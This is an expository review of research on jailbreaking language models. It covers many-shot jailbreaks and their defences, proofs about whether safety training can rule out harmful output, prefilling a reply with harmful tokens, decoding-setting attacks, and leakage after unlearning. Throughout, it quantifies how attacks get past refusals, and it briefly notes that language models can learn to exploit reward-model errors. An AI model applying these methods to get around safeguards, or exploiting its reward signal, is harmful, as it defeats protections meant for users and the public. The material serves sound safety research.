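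The variety of the examples also affects the probability. When Anil and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for help with deception, examples of discrimination alone had no effect, but examples from many categories other than deception worked about as well as examples of deception. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's rate rose from 26% when the text examples came from one category to 42% when they came from eight. These results fit better with a model that has many narrower characters than with one that has a single, generally wicked component. Any kind of misconduct should be evidence for a single wicked component, but among many characters, only a varied set of examples points to one that will do anything.

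### Good examples as counter-evidence

In a mixture, examples of good conduct should push the probability back down. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in prompts of eight, so four harmful examples alone can be compared with four harmful and four harmless ones. Four harmful examples raised the text-only attack's success rates on the seven models by 15 to 22 percentage points, and adding four harmless examples lowered them by only 0.6 to 8 points. This fits Nardo's claim that good conduct is weaker evidence than bad conduct.

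Harmless examples worked better when they came last. Placing five of them just before the final request lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate from 53% to 36%. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a detector, which leaves apparently harmless prompts alone and can refuse the most dangerous ones outright. This defence lowered the rate to 24%. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* had found that models often give more weight to recent evidence, which may explain why position matters.

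*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) goes further and adds just one fixed example of a refusal at the end of the prompt, however many harmful examples come before it, so the defence adds the same number of tokens for any attack. If the model weighed all examples equally, an adversary could cancel the refusal's effect with a few more harmful examples. The defence therefore depends on the last example counting for much more than the others.

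An older result is also hard to explain if the model simply adds up evidence. Anil and colleagues attacked Claude 2.0 with 205 harmful examples about deception and succeeded 61% of the time. Putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt lowered this only to 54%, but written warnings before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. Short warnings seem unlikely to outweigh 205 examples if the model was only judging which character had written the text. The model may instead have treated the warnings as instructions. These defences don't retrain the model, so they don't show whether training can flatten the curve.

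### Training that changed the slope

In at least one experiment, fine-tuning flattened the rise in probability that comes with more examples. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were ordinary conversations, and others were long prompts full of harmful or insulting replies, followed by a proper answer to the final request. In half of these attack prompts, the invented exchanges used imitation speaker labels instead of the model's real ones, as an attacker would have to do if the service removed the real labels from users' messages.

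The researchers then tested the model with up to 48 harmful examples and plotted the logarithm of the surprise against the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. A negative slope means that harmful replies become more likely as the prompt includes more examples. For insults, training changed the slope from −0.013 to 0.001. On two of the three sets of harmful requests, the slope after training was slightly positive, so extra examples made the harmful reply a little less likely. On the third set, it was still negative, at −0.011.

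Training improved the replies as much as the slopes. When the prompt contained 48 examples of insults, two AI judges rated 3 to 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, compared with 97 to 100% of the trained model's. On the harmful requests, training raised the share rated appropriate from between 54 and 79% to at least 96%.

Anil and colleagues had worried that a model might have to lose some of its general ability to learn from examples to resist these prompts, since the same mechanism may be behind that ability and the prompts' effect. Ackerman and Panickssery found no such loss on a task that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. After training, the model also refused fewer harmless requests. The only drawback they found was in style, as the judges preferred the original model's replies in ordinary conversations.

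Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded where the earlier attempt failed because it included prompts with imitation labels. Without these, they report, the effect did not generalise beyond the training set. The length of the training prompts may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on prompts with at most ten harmful examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on as many as 65 examples for insults and 49 for harmful requests, and never tested the model with more examples than it had seen in training.

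Ackerman and Panickssery could not test longer prompts because the model can read only 8,192 tokens. For the set of requests where the slope stayed negative, they estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 examples, or about 32,000 tokens, which is beyond this model's limit but well within the limits of many larger models. They also trained only one small model against one type of attack, so a flat slope here is little evidence about prompts that work by role-play or persuasion.

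A flat curve still matters for the theorem, because it would mean that further harmful examples had stopped counting as evidence. As in the earlier example of abusive users, a mixture can produce a flat curve if its well-behaved component also gives high probability to such messages, which brings β close to zero for that kind of text.

One of Ackerman and Panickssery's side experiments comes close to testing this. They trained the model to predict the harmful replies inside the attack prompts, which should raise the probability that a well-behaved model gives to misconduct in a user's message. The training flattened the curves very well, and the model's own replies still looked good. They did not pursue the method because the model might have been learning the misconduct itself.

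## Can the conclusion be proved without assuming an ill-behaved component?

Nobody has proved the conclusion for a trained model that an adversary can influence only through text. Proofs without the ill-behaved component either assume that the adversary can shift the model's output by a set amount or let the adversary feed the network arbitrary vectors in place of words. Researchers using control theory have mostly measured what prompts can do to particular models, and their main theorem is about outputs that prompts cannot produce.

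### A map of possible replies

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) give a geometric argument in *Mission Impossible*. They split a prompt into a concept, which is its subject matter, and a query, which is the wording around it. In a request to explain how tides work, for example, the tides are the concept. An adversary keeps a harmful concept fixed and varies the query.

For each concept there is a finite list of meaningful replies, some harmful and the rest safe. After any prompt, the model gives these replies probabilities that add up to 1. All such assignments form a shape called a simplex, and the model's assignment after a given prompt is a single point in it. With three replies the simplex is a triangle. Each corner is the assignment where one reply is certain, and the centre is the assignment where each reply has probability one third.

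The harmful zone contains the points where the harmful replies have a combined probability of at least some threshold, say 20%. If one of the three replies is harmful, this zone is a smaller triangle at that reply's corner that covers 64% of the area, leaving 36% for the safe zone. If two are harmful, the safe zone shrinks to a small triangle at the harmless reply's corner, with 4% of the area.

For n replies, of which k are harmful, and a threshold t, the safe zone's share of the simplex is

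Σ C(n−1, i) · tⁱ · (1 − t)^(n−1−i), summed from i = k to n−1.

This is also the chance of getting at least k heads in n − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability t. With 50 harmful replies out of 100 and a threshold of 20%, the chance is about one in 75 billion. It is this small because the random variations of so many replies nearly cancel out, so a point picked at random from this simplex gives the harmful replies about half of the probability.

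Under the same formula, the safe zone covers all but about four millionths of the simplex if only 5 of the 100 replies are harmful. How many replies of each kind there are is partly a matter of convention. A refusal can be worded in as many ways as a set of instructions can, and listing each wording of a refusal separately would enlarge the safe zone without changing the model.

### How far can a prompt move the output?

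In Theorem 2 of Su and colleagues, the adversary can succeed in two ways. The direct request may already put the model's output in the harmful zone. If it doesn't, the adversary can change the query to move the output by up to a distance d.

The distance between two distributions over replies is the sum of the absolute changes in each reply's probability. It is at most 2, which it reaches when the distributions have no reply in common. Any probability that some replies gain must come from others, so a move of distance d can raise the total probability of harmful replies by up to d/2. This requires the harmful replies to still have nonzero probability after safety training, which is plausible because the usual training penalises large departures from the pretrained model.

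The theorem's lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak has the form

1 − c · V.

V is the share of the simplex that lies in the safe zone and more than d from the harmful zone. The factor c is the highest concentration of trained models anywhere in that region, compared with an even spread over the whole simplex. The chance is over the models that training could produce, not over the adversary's prompts.

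The table applies this to 100 replies, 5 of them harmful, with a threshold of 20% and models spread evenly (c = 1).

| Distance d | Most that a move can add to the probability of harm | Chance of a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0004% |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 0.05% |
| 0.2 | 10 points | 2.5% |
| 0.3 | 15 points | 44% |
| 0.4 | 20 points | 100% |

In this example, nearly all of the adversary's success comes from the assumed move. At a distance of 0.4, the adversary succeeds against every model, even one that almost never gives a harmful reply to the direct request, because the move alone adds the required 20 points. The same happens whenever the threshold is no higher than d/2, so in those cases the conclusion is already contained in the assumption.

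The assumption excludes the model that ignores its prompt. No prompt changes that model's output, so d is zero and the probability of harm stays the same. For a real model, d has to be measured. Kapoor and colleagues measured how much jailbreak templates raised the probability of harm. The rise they found requires d to be at least 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, but only at least 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures suggest that d varies a lot between models, and the proof doesn't rule out training that makes it small.

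The factor c is a further weakness, because developers train their models to end up in the safe zone. If 99.9% of the models that training might produce lie there, more than d from the harmful zone, then c · V is at least 0.999, and the theorem's lower bound on the chance of a jailbreak is at most 0.1%. If those models are also concentrated in one part of the region, c · V exceeds 1, so the bound is negative and gives no information. The theorem is therefore weakest for the models whose safety training worked best, although the abstract calls jailbreaking unpreventable "under reasonable assumptions".

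### A safer reference point for training

Su and colleagues also propose a change to safety training, called E-RLHF. Training on human preferences normally includes a penalty that grows as the model's replies to a prompt diverge from the original model's. For a harmful prompt, this penalty keeps the model close to an original that may well comply. E-RLHF instead compares the model's replies with the original model's replies to a safer version of the prompt. The change does not make training more expensive.

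They compared models trained with and without it on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, under a range of known attacks. The attacks' average success rate fell from 42.00% to 36.95% on HarmBench and from 28.40% to 20.89% on AdvBench. On MT-Bench, a test of general usefulness scored out of 10, the two models scored 6.8 and 6.6, so the change made little difference to ordinary conversations.

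This is a modest gain, since more than a third of the HarmBench attempts still succeeded. The results also don't test Theorem 2. They show that these particular models could still be jailbroken and that the training objective matters, but not whether a better objective could eliminate jailbreaks entirely.

### Every output has an input

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025, revised 2026) proves that the usual transformer design is surjective, meaning that for every possible output there is an input that produces it. The proof does not rely on assumptions about training or about how outputs are distributed.

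A transformer is a stack of blocks. In most current models, each step inside a block first normalises its input, then applies some function to the result, and finally adds the original input back on:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Here x is a vector and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales any vector to a standard size. f is the function the network has learned at that step.

The one-dimensional case shows why g is surjective. Suppose that f, given a normalised input, always returns a value between −1 and +1, and that the target output is 10. Then g(9) is at most 10 and g(11) is at least 10. Since g is continuous, it must equal 10 somewhere between 9 and 11. The same reasoning works for any target.

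In more dimensions, the proof takes four steps:

1. Normalised vectors never exceed a certain size, and f is continuous, so the length of f(LN(x)) never exceeds some number M.
2. An input x produces the target y if x = y − f(LN(x)). Call the right-hand side F(x).
3. F(x) is never longer than the length of y plus M. F therefore maps every point of a large enough ball around zero to a point in the same ball.
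4. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was. At that point x = F(x), so g(x) = y.

The proof extends to whole sequences of vectors and to a stack of such steps, because a chain of surjective functions is surjective. It also covers other normalisation methods, as long as they are continuous and bounded. The proof doesn't depend on what f computes, so safety training can't change the result.

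The proof depends on the addition of the original input. Jiang and Haghtalab show that without it, softmax attention, the part of a block that combines information from different positions, can fail to be surjective. The other main part, a small two-layer network, can also fail to be surjective. For example, if such a network uses the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies the results by positive weights, its output cannot fall below a certain value.

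Surjectivity does not show that a model is capable. If every weight in f is zero, g returns its input and is still surjective. The theorem is also about the vector that the last block produces, before the final layer turns it into token probabilities, so a final layer of zeros would still make every token equally likely.

In an ordinary model, however, the result removes the problem Grivas and colleagues had cautioned about, that the rest of the network might never generate the vector a token needs. An adversary who can choose any input vectors can make the blocks generate any vector. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that the adversary can therefore push a token's probability as close to 1 as desired, if some direction separates the token's own vector from all the others. In practice the probability may not get that close, because models such as GPT-2 normalise the vector again before computing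 the scores.

Under greedy decoding, surjectivity therefore lets an adversary who controls the vectors make any separable token the top choice, whereas positivity does not.

### GPT-2 prints a newspaper it never read

Jiang and Haghtalab tested the idea on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. They used 20 sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, which GPT-2 cannot have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words.

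They worked through each target one position at a time. At each position, they started with a vector of zeros and adjusted it 200 times to reduce the difference between the network's output there and the output they wanted. They then fixed the vector and moved on to the next position. This took about ten seconds per token and succeeded for all 45 targets.

The method gives the adversary a great deal of control. In the smallest version of GPT-2, each input vector consists of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the adversary uses over 12,000 bits of input to determine one output token, while choosing a token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes fewer than 16 bits. The adversary must also know the whole text in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab reasonably conclude from this that, in copyright disputes, a model's ability to output a sentence doesn't by itself show that the sentence was in its training data,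 especially if the input was unusual.

### Why the proof does not reach ordinary prompts

Each token has one fixed vector, so someone typing into a chatbot can supply only vectors from a finite list. All possible text prompts could therefore be put in one endless numbered list, and so could the output vectors they produce. Such a list takes up no volume in the continuous space of possible output vectors, so text prompts miss almost all of the outputs that the theorem covers. They might still reach every output that matters, since many vectors lead to the same token, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

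Generating text one token at a time is a separate obstacle. In the GPT-2 demonstration, the researchers chose a new vector for every position, but in ordinary use the adversary controls only the prompt, and the model's output then becomes its next input. Jiang and Haghtalab prove in an appendix (Theorem B.3) that surjectivity then fails after two steps, even when the prompt consists of freely chosen vectors and the network receives its raw output vector back.

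This is because each block adds its input to its output, which is also what made the first proof work. Each block changes the vector it receives by only a limited amount, so the whole stack can move a vector by at most some distance C. The second step takes the first output as its input, so no setting of the weights can produce a second output more than C away from the first.

Theorem B.3 rules out a general guarantee that every two-token text has an input that produces it, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Two vectors that lie close together can stand for quite different tokens, so every two-token text might still be reachable. The first theorem still guarantees that an adversary who can insert vectors can control the first generated token, as long as that token is separable. The rest of the output depends on the model.

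The paper's introduction nonetheless concludes that, at least in theory, safety training on several common designs cannot prevent harmful output. Jiang and Haghtalab later acknowledge that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks through prompts, and call this limitation "arguably reassuring". The introduction's conclusion holds for people who can feed vectors into the network, such as those who run an open model on their own computers. But they can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so the attack in the theorems adds little to what they could already do.

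The result matters more for systems whose normal inputs are continuous. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it in steps. If the refinement adds no further randomness, then for almost any setting of the network's weights, every image has some starting noise that leads to it. Jiang and Haghtalab similarly prove that, for a type of robot controller, nearly any sequence of movements can be caused by some sequence of observations. Their proof allows the observations to take any value, but a real camera records only a limited range.

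Robots also differ from chatbots in what the attacker has to know. With a chatbot, surjectivity alone only lets attackers obtain text they already have. But an attacker who wants a drone to crash into something may well know the path it has to take. Jiang and Haghtalab add that knowing part of a text can be enough. If an attacker can force the opening of a reply, which need not contain anything secret, the model may continue with information the attacker didn't have. That continuation depends on what the model has learned and how it responds to the opening, which surjectivity doesn't describe.

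### What short prompts can reach

Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, studies how inputs steer a system. A system's reachable set contains every output that some allowed input can produce from a given starting point. *What's the Magic Word?* applied this concept to language models in 2023. The starting point is a piece of text that the user cannot change, and the allowed inputs are prompts of at most k tokens placed before it. The user may not write the desired output into the text, and the model uses greedy decoding.

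The paper's main theorem limits what a prompt can do to a single self-attention layer. Such a layer produces, at each position, a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can draw on. Some of these belong to the fixed text and some to the prompt. To reach a target, the prompt has to cancel the part of the fixed text's contribution that points at right angles to the target. Write r for the length of that part when there is no prompt. The theorem shows that the target is unreachable if

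r > k · g,

where g depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the largest size a token's vector can have.

With r = 12 and g = 2, for instance, no prompt of up to five tokens can reach the target. At six tokens the condition no longer holds, so the theorem doesn't determine whether the target is reachable. The limit loosens in proportion to the length of the prompt, so it offers little protection against an adversary who can use thousands of tokens. The theorem also covers only a single layer, without the added input that made whole blocks surjective.

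The theorem for self-attention can only rule outputs out, so the researchers searched for prompts to find outputs that are reachable. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review of this field, a successful search gives a lower bound on the reachable set, while the theorem gives an upper bound.

The researchers tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on excerpts from Wikipedia, with prompts of up to 10 tokens and a single token as the target:

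| Target token | Share of targets reached |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next | at least 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model thought most likely | at least 85% |
| Any token, sampled evenly from most to least likely (Falcon-7b) | 46% |

The first test used 5,000 excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens. Its high success rate is not surprising, because the model often already gives the actual next token a high probability.

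The evenly sampled targets are more relevant to the argument about harmful text. Among the targets that the search reached, the length of the prompt hardly depended on the token's starting probability. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer, so a low starting probability doesn't guarantee that a token is out of reach.

These results don't fit the simple picture in which the adversary needs a longer prompt for each step down in probability. In Wolf and colleagues' formula, the prompt length guaranteed to work grows with the logarithm of one divided by the prior weight. The experiment doesn't refute that formula, because the prior weight applies to a whole pattern of behaviour, not to any particular token. Making one token likely also isn't a jailbreak, since a harmful reply needs hundreds of coherent tokens. The researchers who ran the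 experiment left longer outputs to later work.

### Newer tests of control

More recently, *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) examined whether users can steer a property of a model's whole reply, such as its length or formality, to any desired value over several turns of conversation. It calls a model controllable if users can reach every value from nearly every way of starting the conversation.

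In one experiment, researchers asked three small chat models for a story with a particular degree of formality, from 0 to 1. After each attempt, they told the model its story's score and repeated the target. Without examples in the first request, none of the models became fully controllable within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B became fully controllable, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models often overshot the target despite the feedback.

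Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones covered more of the range, but even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for scores picked at random. Results also depended on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfect at producing odd or even numbers on request. Cheng and colleagues conclude that control is "surprisingly fragile".

It would be a mistake to read this as evidence that models are hard to jailbreak. The method draws inputs at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, and then counts which outputs appear. The number of samples needed is at least N and at least

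log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

where N is the number of possible kinds of output. With this many samples, every kind that occurs with a probability of at least p will have appeared at least once, with a confidence of 1 − δ. For two kinds of output, harmful and harmless, a confidence of 95% and p = 1%, this takes 368 samples. If all of them are harmless, the tester can be confident that fewer than 1% of inputs from this distribution lead to harm. Lowering p to one in a million takes about 3.7 million samples.

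Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the chosen distribution, so the test can miss a jailbreak, as can a developer's logs of ordinary traffic. In the formality test, the inputs were fixed sentences in which only the numbers changed. The researchers had checked by hand that some input could produce the requested scores, so the gaps reflect the limits of those sentences. *Controllable AI* (2026), which reproduces the results for Gemma3-4B, describes most of the range as "provably-not-reachable" when the prompt contains no examples. That is true only for the kind of conversation the experiment allowed.

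### Transformers that prompts can program

Another group of proofs seems to answer the question. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves that there is a single finite-size transformer that can compute any computable function, given the right prompt. A function that outputs a particular harmful text is computable, so some prompt would make this transformer write that text.

The proof shows that such a transformer exists, but it doesn't show that any chatbot is one. The transformer's designers choose its weights so that it runs the prompt as a program. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, raise this objection to earlier proofs of this kind, which depend on particular weights that training isn't guaranteed to find or even come close to.

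Hsu and Lai remove that dependence by using untrained networks with random weights. They prove that, with probability 1, such a network with a single attention layer can approximate any function in a broad class if the user supplies the right soft prompt. The functions in this class return one number for each query and must not change too abruptly.

The construction puts nearly all the information about the function in the prompt, so it does not show that prompting can make any network do anything. Each vector in the prompt encodes a sample query and the answer the function should give. For a new query, the attention layer returns an average of the stored answers, counting those for the most similar sample queries most. The network's weights supply only a general way to look up answers.

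Greater accuracy requires more stored answers, and the number rises steeply with the complexity of the queries. For well-behaved functions, halving the squared error takes roughly 2.8 times as many prompt vectors with one variable and about 64 times as many with ten.

An adversary who wrote such a prompt would already have to know the answers, as with a prompt that quotes the harmful text. A program for the transformer in *Ask, and it shall be given* can be much shorter than its output, but it must still contain either the dangerous information or a method for working it out. Jailbreaks are dangerous mainly because a trained model has knowledge in its weights that the adversary lacks. Proofs about specially built or untrained networks do not show whether a prompt can always extract that knowledge.

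## Can safety fine-tuning bring the probability to zero?

Safety fine-tuning cannot bring the probability of a harmful reply to exactly zero. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, and the most common training objective doesn't aim for zero. Developers can get exact zeros by excluding improbable tokens when the model generates text, but a different prompt can make those tokens probable enough to be included. Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, which works better than suppressing it afterwards, though a prompt can supply some of the missing knowledge.

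### What reward training aims for

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety fine-tuning, developers train a second network, the reward model, to score replies as human raters would. They then adjust the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from the pretrained model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the pretrained model gives reply y after some fixed prompt, π(y) for its probability after fine-tuning, and r(y) for its score. Training maximises

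E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E is the average over replies drawn from π, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

The best possible distribution under this objective, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof needs only one substitution. Solving the formula for the score gives r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z. Putting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

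λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a similarly short proof and notes that the result was known from older work that treats control as a form of inference.

The exponential of a finite score is always positive, so ideal training multiplies the probability the pretrained model gave each reply by a positive number. Any reply the pretrained model could give is still possible after training.

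Suppose the pretrained model gives a harmful reply with probability 0.1 and a harmless one otherwise. The harmful reply scores 5 points lower, and λ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of harm by exp(−5/0.5), or e⁻¹⁰, about one in 22,000. The odds fall from 1/9 to about 0.000005, which is a probability of about 5 in a million. Each further point of difference would divide this probability by about 7.4. A difference of 10 points would bring it to about 2 in ten billion, but only an infinitely low score would bring it to zero.

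Without the penalty, the best distribution would put all its probability on the highest-scoring reply. Harmful replies would have a probability of zero, but so would every other reply except that one. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite many experiments in which training for reward alone made a model's text less fluent and more repetitive.

For strict rules such as never swearing, they also describe a target that sets the probability of every forbidden text to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. However, a network with a softmax can only approach this target, and someone has to supply a rule that recognises every forbidden text. The modified objective that Su and colleagues proposed lowers the starting probability of harm but keeps it positive.

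### What the formula leaves out

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and an adversary can choose another. Suppose the harmful reply scores 5 points lower after every prompt, so that ideal training always divides its odds by 22,000. A prompt that makes the pretrained model give the harmful reply 99.9% of the time would still work 4% of the time after training, and one that does so 99.9999% of the time would still work 98% of the time. In Wolf and colleagues' mixture, where each sentence adds 5 nats of evidence, two more sentences in the prompt could offset this reduction, which is about 10 nats.

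Real training also covers only a sample of prompts. The model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how well the training generalises, which the formula doesn't describe.

Another gap is that the reward model only approximates human judgement. If it mistakenly scores some harmful reply 2 points above the harmless ones, the same formula multiplies the odds of that reply by e⁴, or about 55. Korbak and colleagues warn that reward models make such errors and that a language model can learn to exploit them.

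Training may also stop well short of the optimum. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. Progress also slows as harmful replies become rare, because this kind of training uses replies that the model itself produces. A reply with a probability of 5 in a million appears about once in 200,000 samples, so the reward model can rarely penalise it.

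### Harmful probability beneath a refusal

A model that refuses a request can still give a harmful reply some probability. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that probability for four small models, and their estimates ranged from 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.211 for Mistral-7B, with both sizes of Qwen2.5 at 0.004. Ten independently sampled replies to a request would include a harmful one 91% of the time if the probability were 0.211, and 2% of the time if it were 0.002.

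Adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations is impossible in practice, so the researchers built a small tree of likely ones. At each point they kept the most probable tokens until these covered 99% of the probability, but never more than two. After eight tokens, the tree has at most 256 (2⁸) branches. Another language model labelled each branch as harmful or safe, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

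The method can underestimate or overestimate the probability of harmful text. If two tokens cover at least 99% of the probability at each step, the tree holds at least 92% of the total. If they cover only 80% at each step, it holds 17%, and the remaining 83% counts as unknown. Some of that could be harmful, so a low estimate does not prove that a model is safe. The estimate can also be too high because the judge is given only eight tokens. It may label a reply harmful because it opens by agreeing to help, even if the rest would have contained nothing dangerous. A different judge would also give different figures.

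The estimates still helped identify effective jailbreak templates. When the researchers used the template that the tree ranked highest for each request, sampled replies were harmful 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as with a template picked at random. But a low estimated probability of harmful text did not keep a model safe from jailbreaks. Llama had the lowest estimate of the four models, yet at least one of the 18 templates drew a harmful reply from it for 77% of the requests. For the other three models, the figure was 100%.

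### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusals can be fragile partly because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful instructions. Over 96% of the chat models' replies opened with one of a few stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize".

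Starting a reply with one of these phrases makes harmful replies much rarer, even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretrained models had already learned how a text continues after a refusal, so safety training only had to make the refusal's first words likely.

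Qi and colleagues then measured the KL divergence between the chat and pretrained versions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the pretrained model would. When they gave Llama's chat version the first five tokens of a harmful answer as the start of its own, it produced harmful text 42% of the time.

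The paper gives a hypothetical extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful reply's first token to exactly zero but leaves the rest of the reply certain once that token appears. The whole reply then has zero probability after the ordinary request. However, anything that gets the first token written, such as a different prompt, will produce all of it.

The formula for the optimum doesn't predict such shallow training. Suppose the pretrained model, after five harmful tokens, would switch to refusing only 1% of the time. If switching raises the reward by 5, the optimal model with λ = 0.5 would switch more than 99% of the time. Real training falls short because the objective averages over the model's own replies. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never reaches the sixth token of a harmful answer, so it loses almost no reward by behaving badly there.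 Human-written examples don't fill the gap, since people seldom write a refusal that starts with half of a harmful answer.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote such examples artificially. They fine-tuned Llama's chat version on 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. In half of these pairs, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after this training.

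| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer fixed | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens fixed | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI requests) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench requests) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied decoding settings (HEx-PHI requests) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings (MaliciousInstruct requests) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

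The model stayed nearly as useful after this training. Its replies to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. But none of the attacks' success rates fell to zero. The only one of these attacks that works purely through the prompt, by adding optimised text, still succeeded almost one time in five. Teaching a model to recover from a bad start helps less against a prompt that also affects everything the model writes afterwards.

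### Attempts to make safety deeper

Later work has tried to explain why the training is shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes it to how training adds up errors over the tokens of a reply, which gives early tokens more influence on the weights. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that once a refusal has begun, the pretrained model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens add little to the training.

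If the pretrained model gives the correct next token a probability of at least p, the training signal from that token is provably at most proportional to √(2(1 − p)). At p = 0.99 this factor is 0.14, so the signal is weak. In measurements on two Llama models, however, p rose sharply over the first few tokens and then levelled off at about one half. At that value the factor is 1, so the bound places no useful limit on the signal. The measurements are consistent with the signal weakening after the first few tokens, but the proof doesn't establish this for the models tested.

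Lyu and colleagues also found that inserting a short piece of harmful text, even in the middle of a long refusal, could lead the model to continue with harmful content. They therefore train models to recover from harmful text inserted anywhere in the reply, choosing the most damaging of several insertions.

A model may internally represent a reply as harmful while still producing it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. These signs appear mainly when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and only weakly in the reply's own tokens.

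Several newer training methods change the model's predictions further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents training pairs in stages. Across three models, this raised a measure of how strongly training suppresses unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models that reason before answering, and reports that their KL divergence from the original model stays high throughout the text on harmful requests and very low on general ones. These deeper effects don't establish that the probability of harmful text is zero, because a large divergence shows only that training has changed the model's predictions, not how much harmful probability is left.

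*ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately relies on an early decision by training the model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision before replying. When the researchers overwrote that decision, they could make the reply safer or less safe. The training also made the reply itself harder to steer, but much of the protection still depends on the model getting one judgement right.

### Cutting off improbable tokens

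Top-p sampling can set a token's probability to exactly zero. Suppose the sampler keeps the most likely tokens until they cover 90% of the probability. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 95%, the sampler drops every other token, and the model always starts by refusing. Now suppose another prompt lowers that token's probability to 85%, and the next most likely token, which opens a harmful reply, has 10%. The sampler keeps both and rescales them, so the harmful opening has a probability of about 10.5%.

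A modest change in the network's probabilities thus takes the harmful opening from impossible to fairly likely. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would see no harmful replies, however many samples they drew, but this would not show that the probability is zero for other prompts.

Truncation may not reduce the probability of harmful text to zero, even for an ordinary request. Kapoor and colleagues' tree is already strictly truncated, with at most two tokens at each step, and 21% of Mistral's probability still led to continuations that the judge labelled harmful. A sampler with the same rule would rescale the probabilities of the tokens it kept, which could only increase that figure.

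The zeros also depend on who controls the sampler. Someone who runs an open model can turn truncation off or raise the temperature, and some online services let users change these settings. The attacks in the table that varied decoding settings had success rates of 55 to 84% before the extra training. Su and colleagues limit their analysis to fixed settings because different settings give a different distribution.

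### Unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, such as facts that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers often test it by asking about the removed facts under greedy decoding, which can overstate its success. In one set of tests, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) found that unlearning appeared successful under greedy decoding, but the upper bound on the expected leakage was above 10% for 38% of the questions.

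In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model reveals a fact it was trained to forget when a user asks the same question many times. If each reply reveals the fact with probability p, the chance that at least one of k replies does is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and 64 replies, this is 47%. On three standard tests, leakage rose sharply with the number of replies for almost all unlearning methods and sampling settings. The researchers' explanation resembles the one for shallow safety training. They say that unlearning makes the first token of the answer unlikely, but once random sampling picks it, the rest follows with high confidence.

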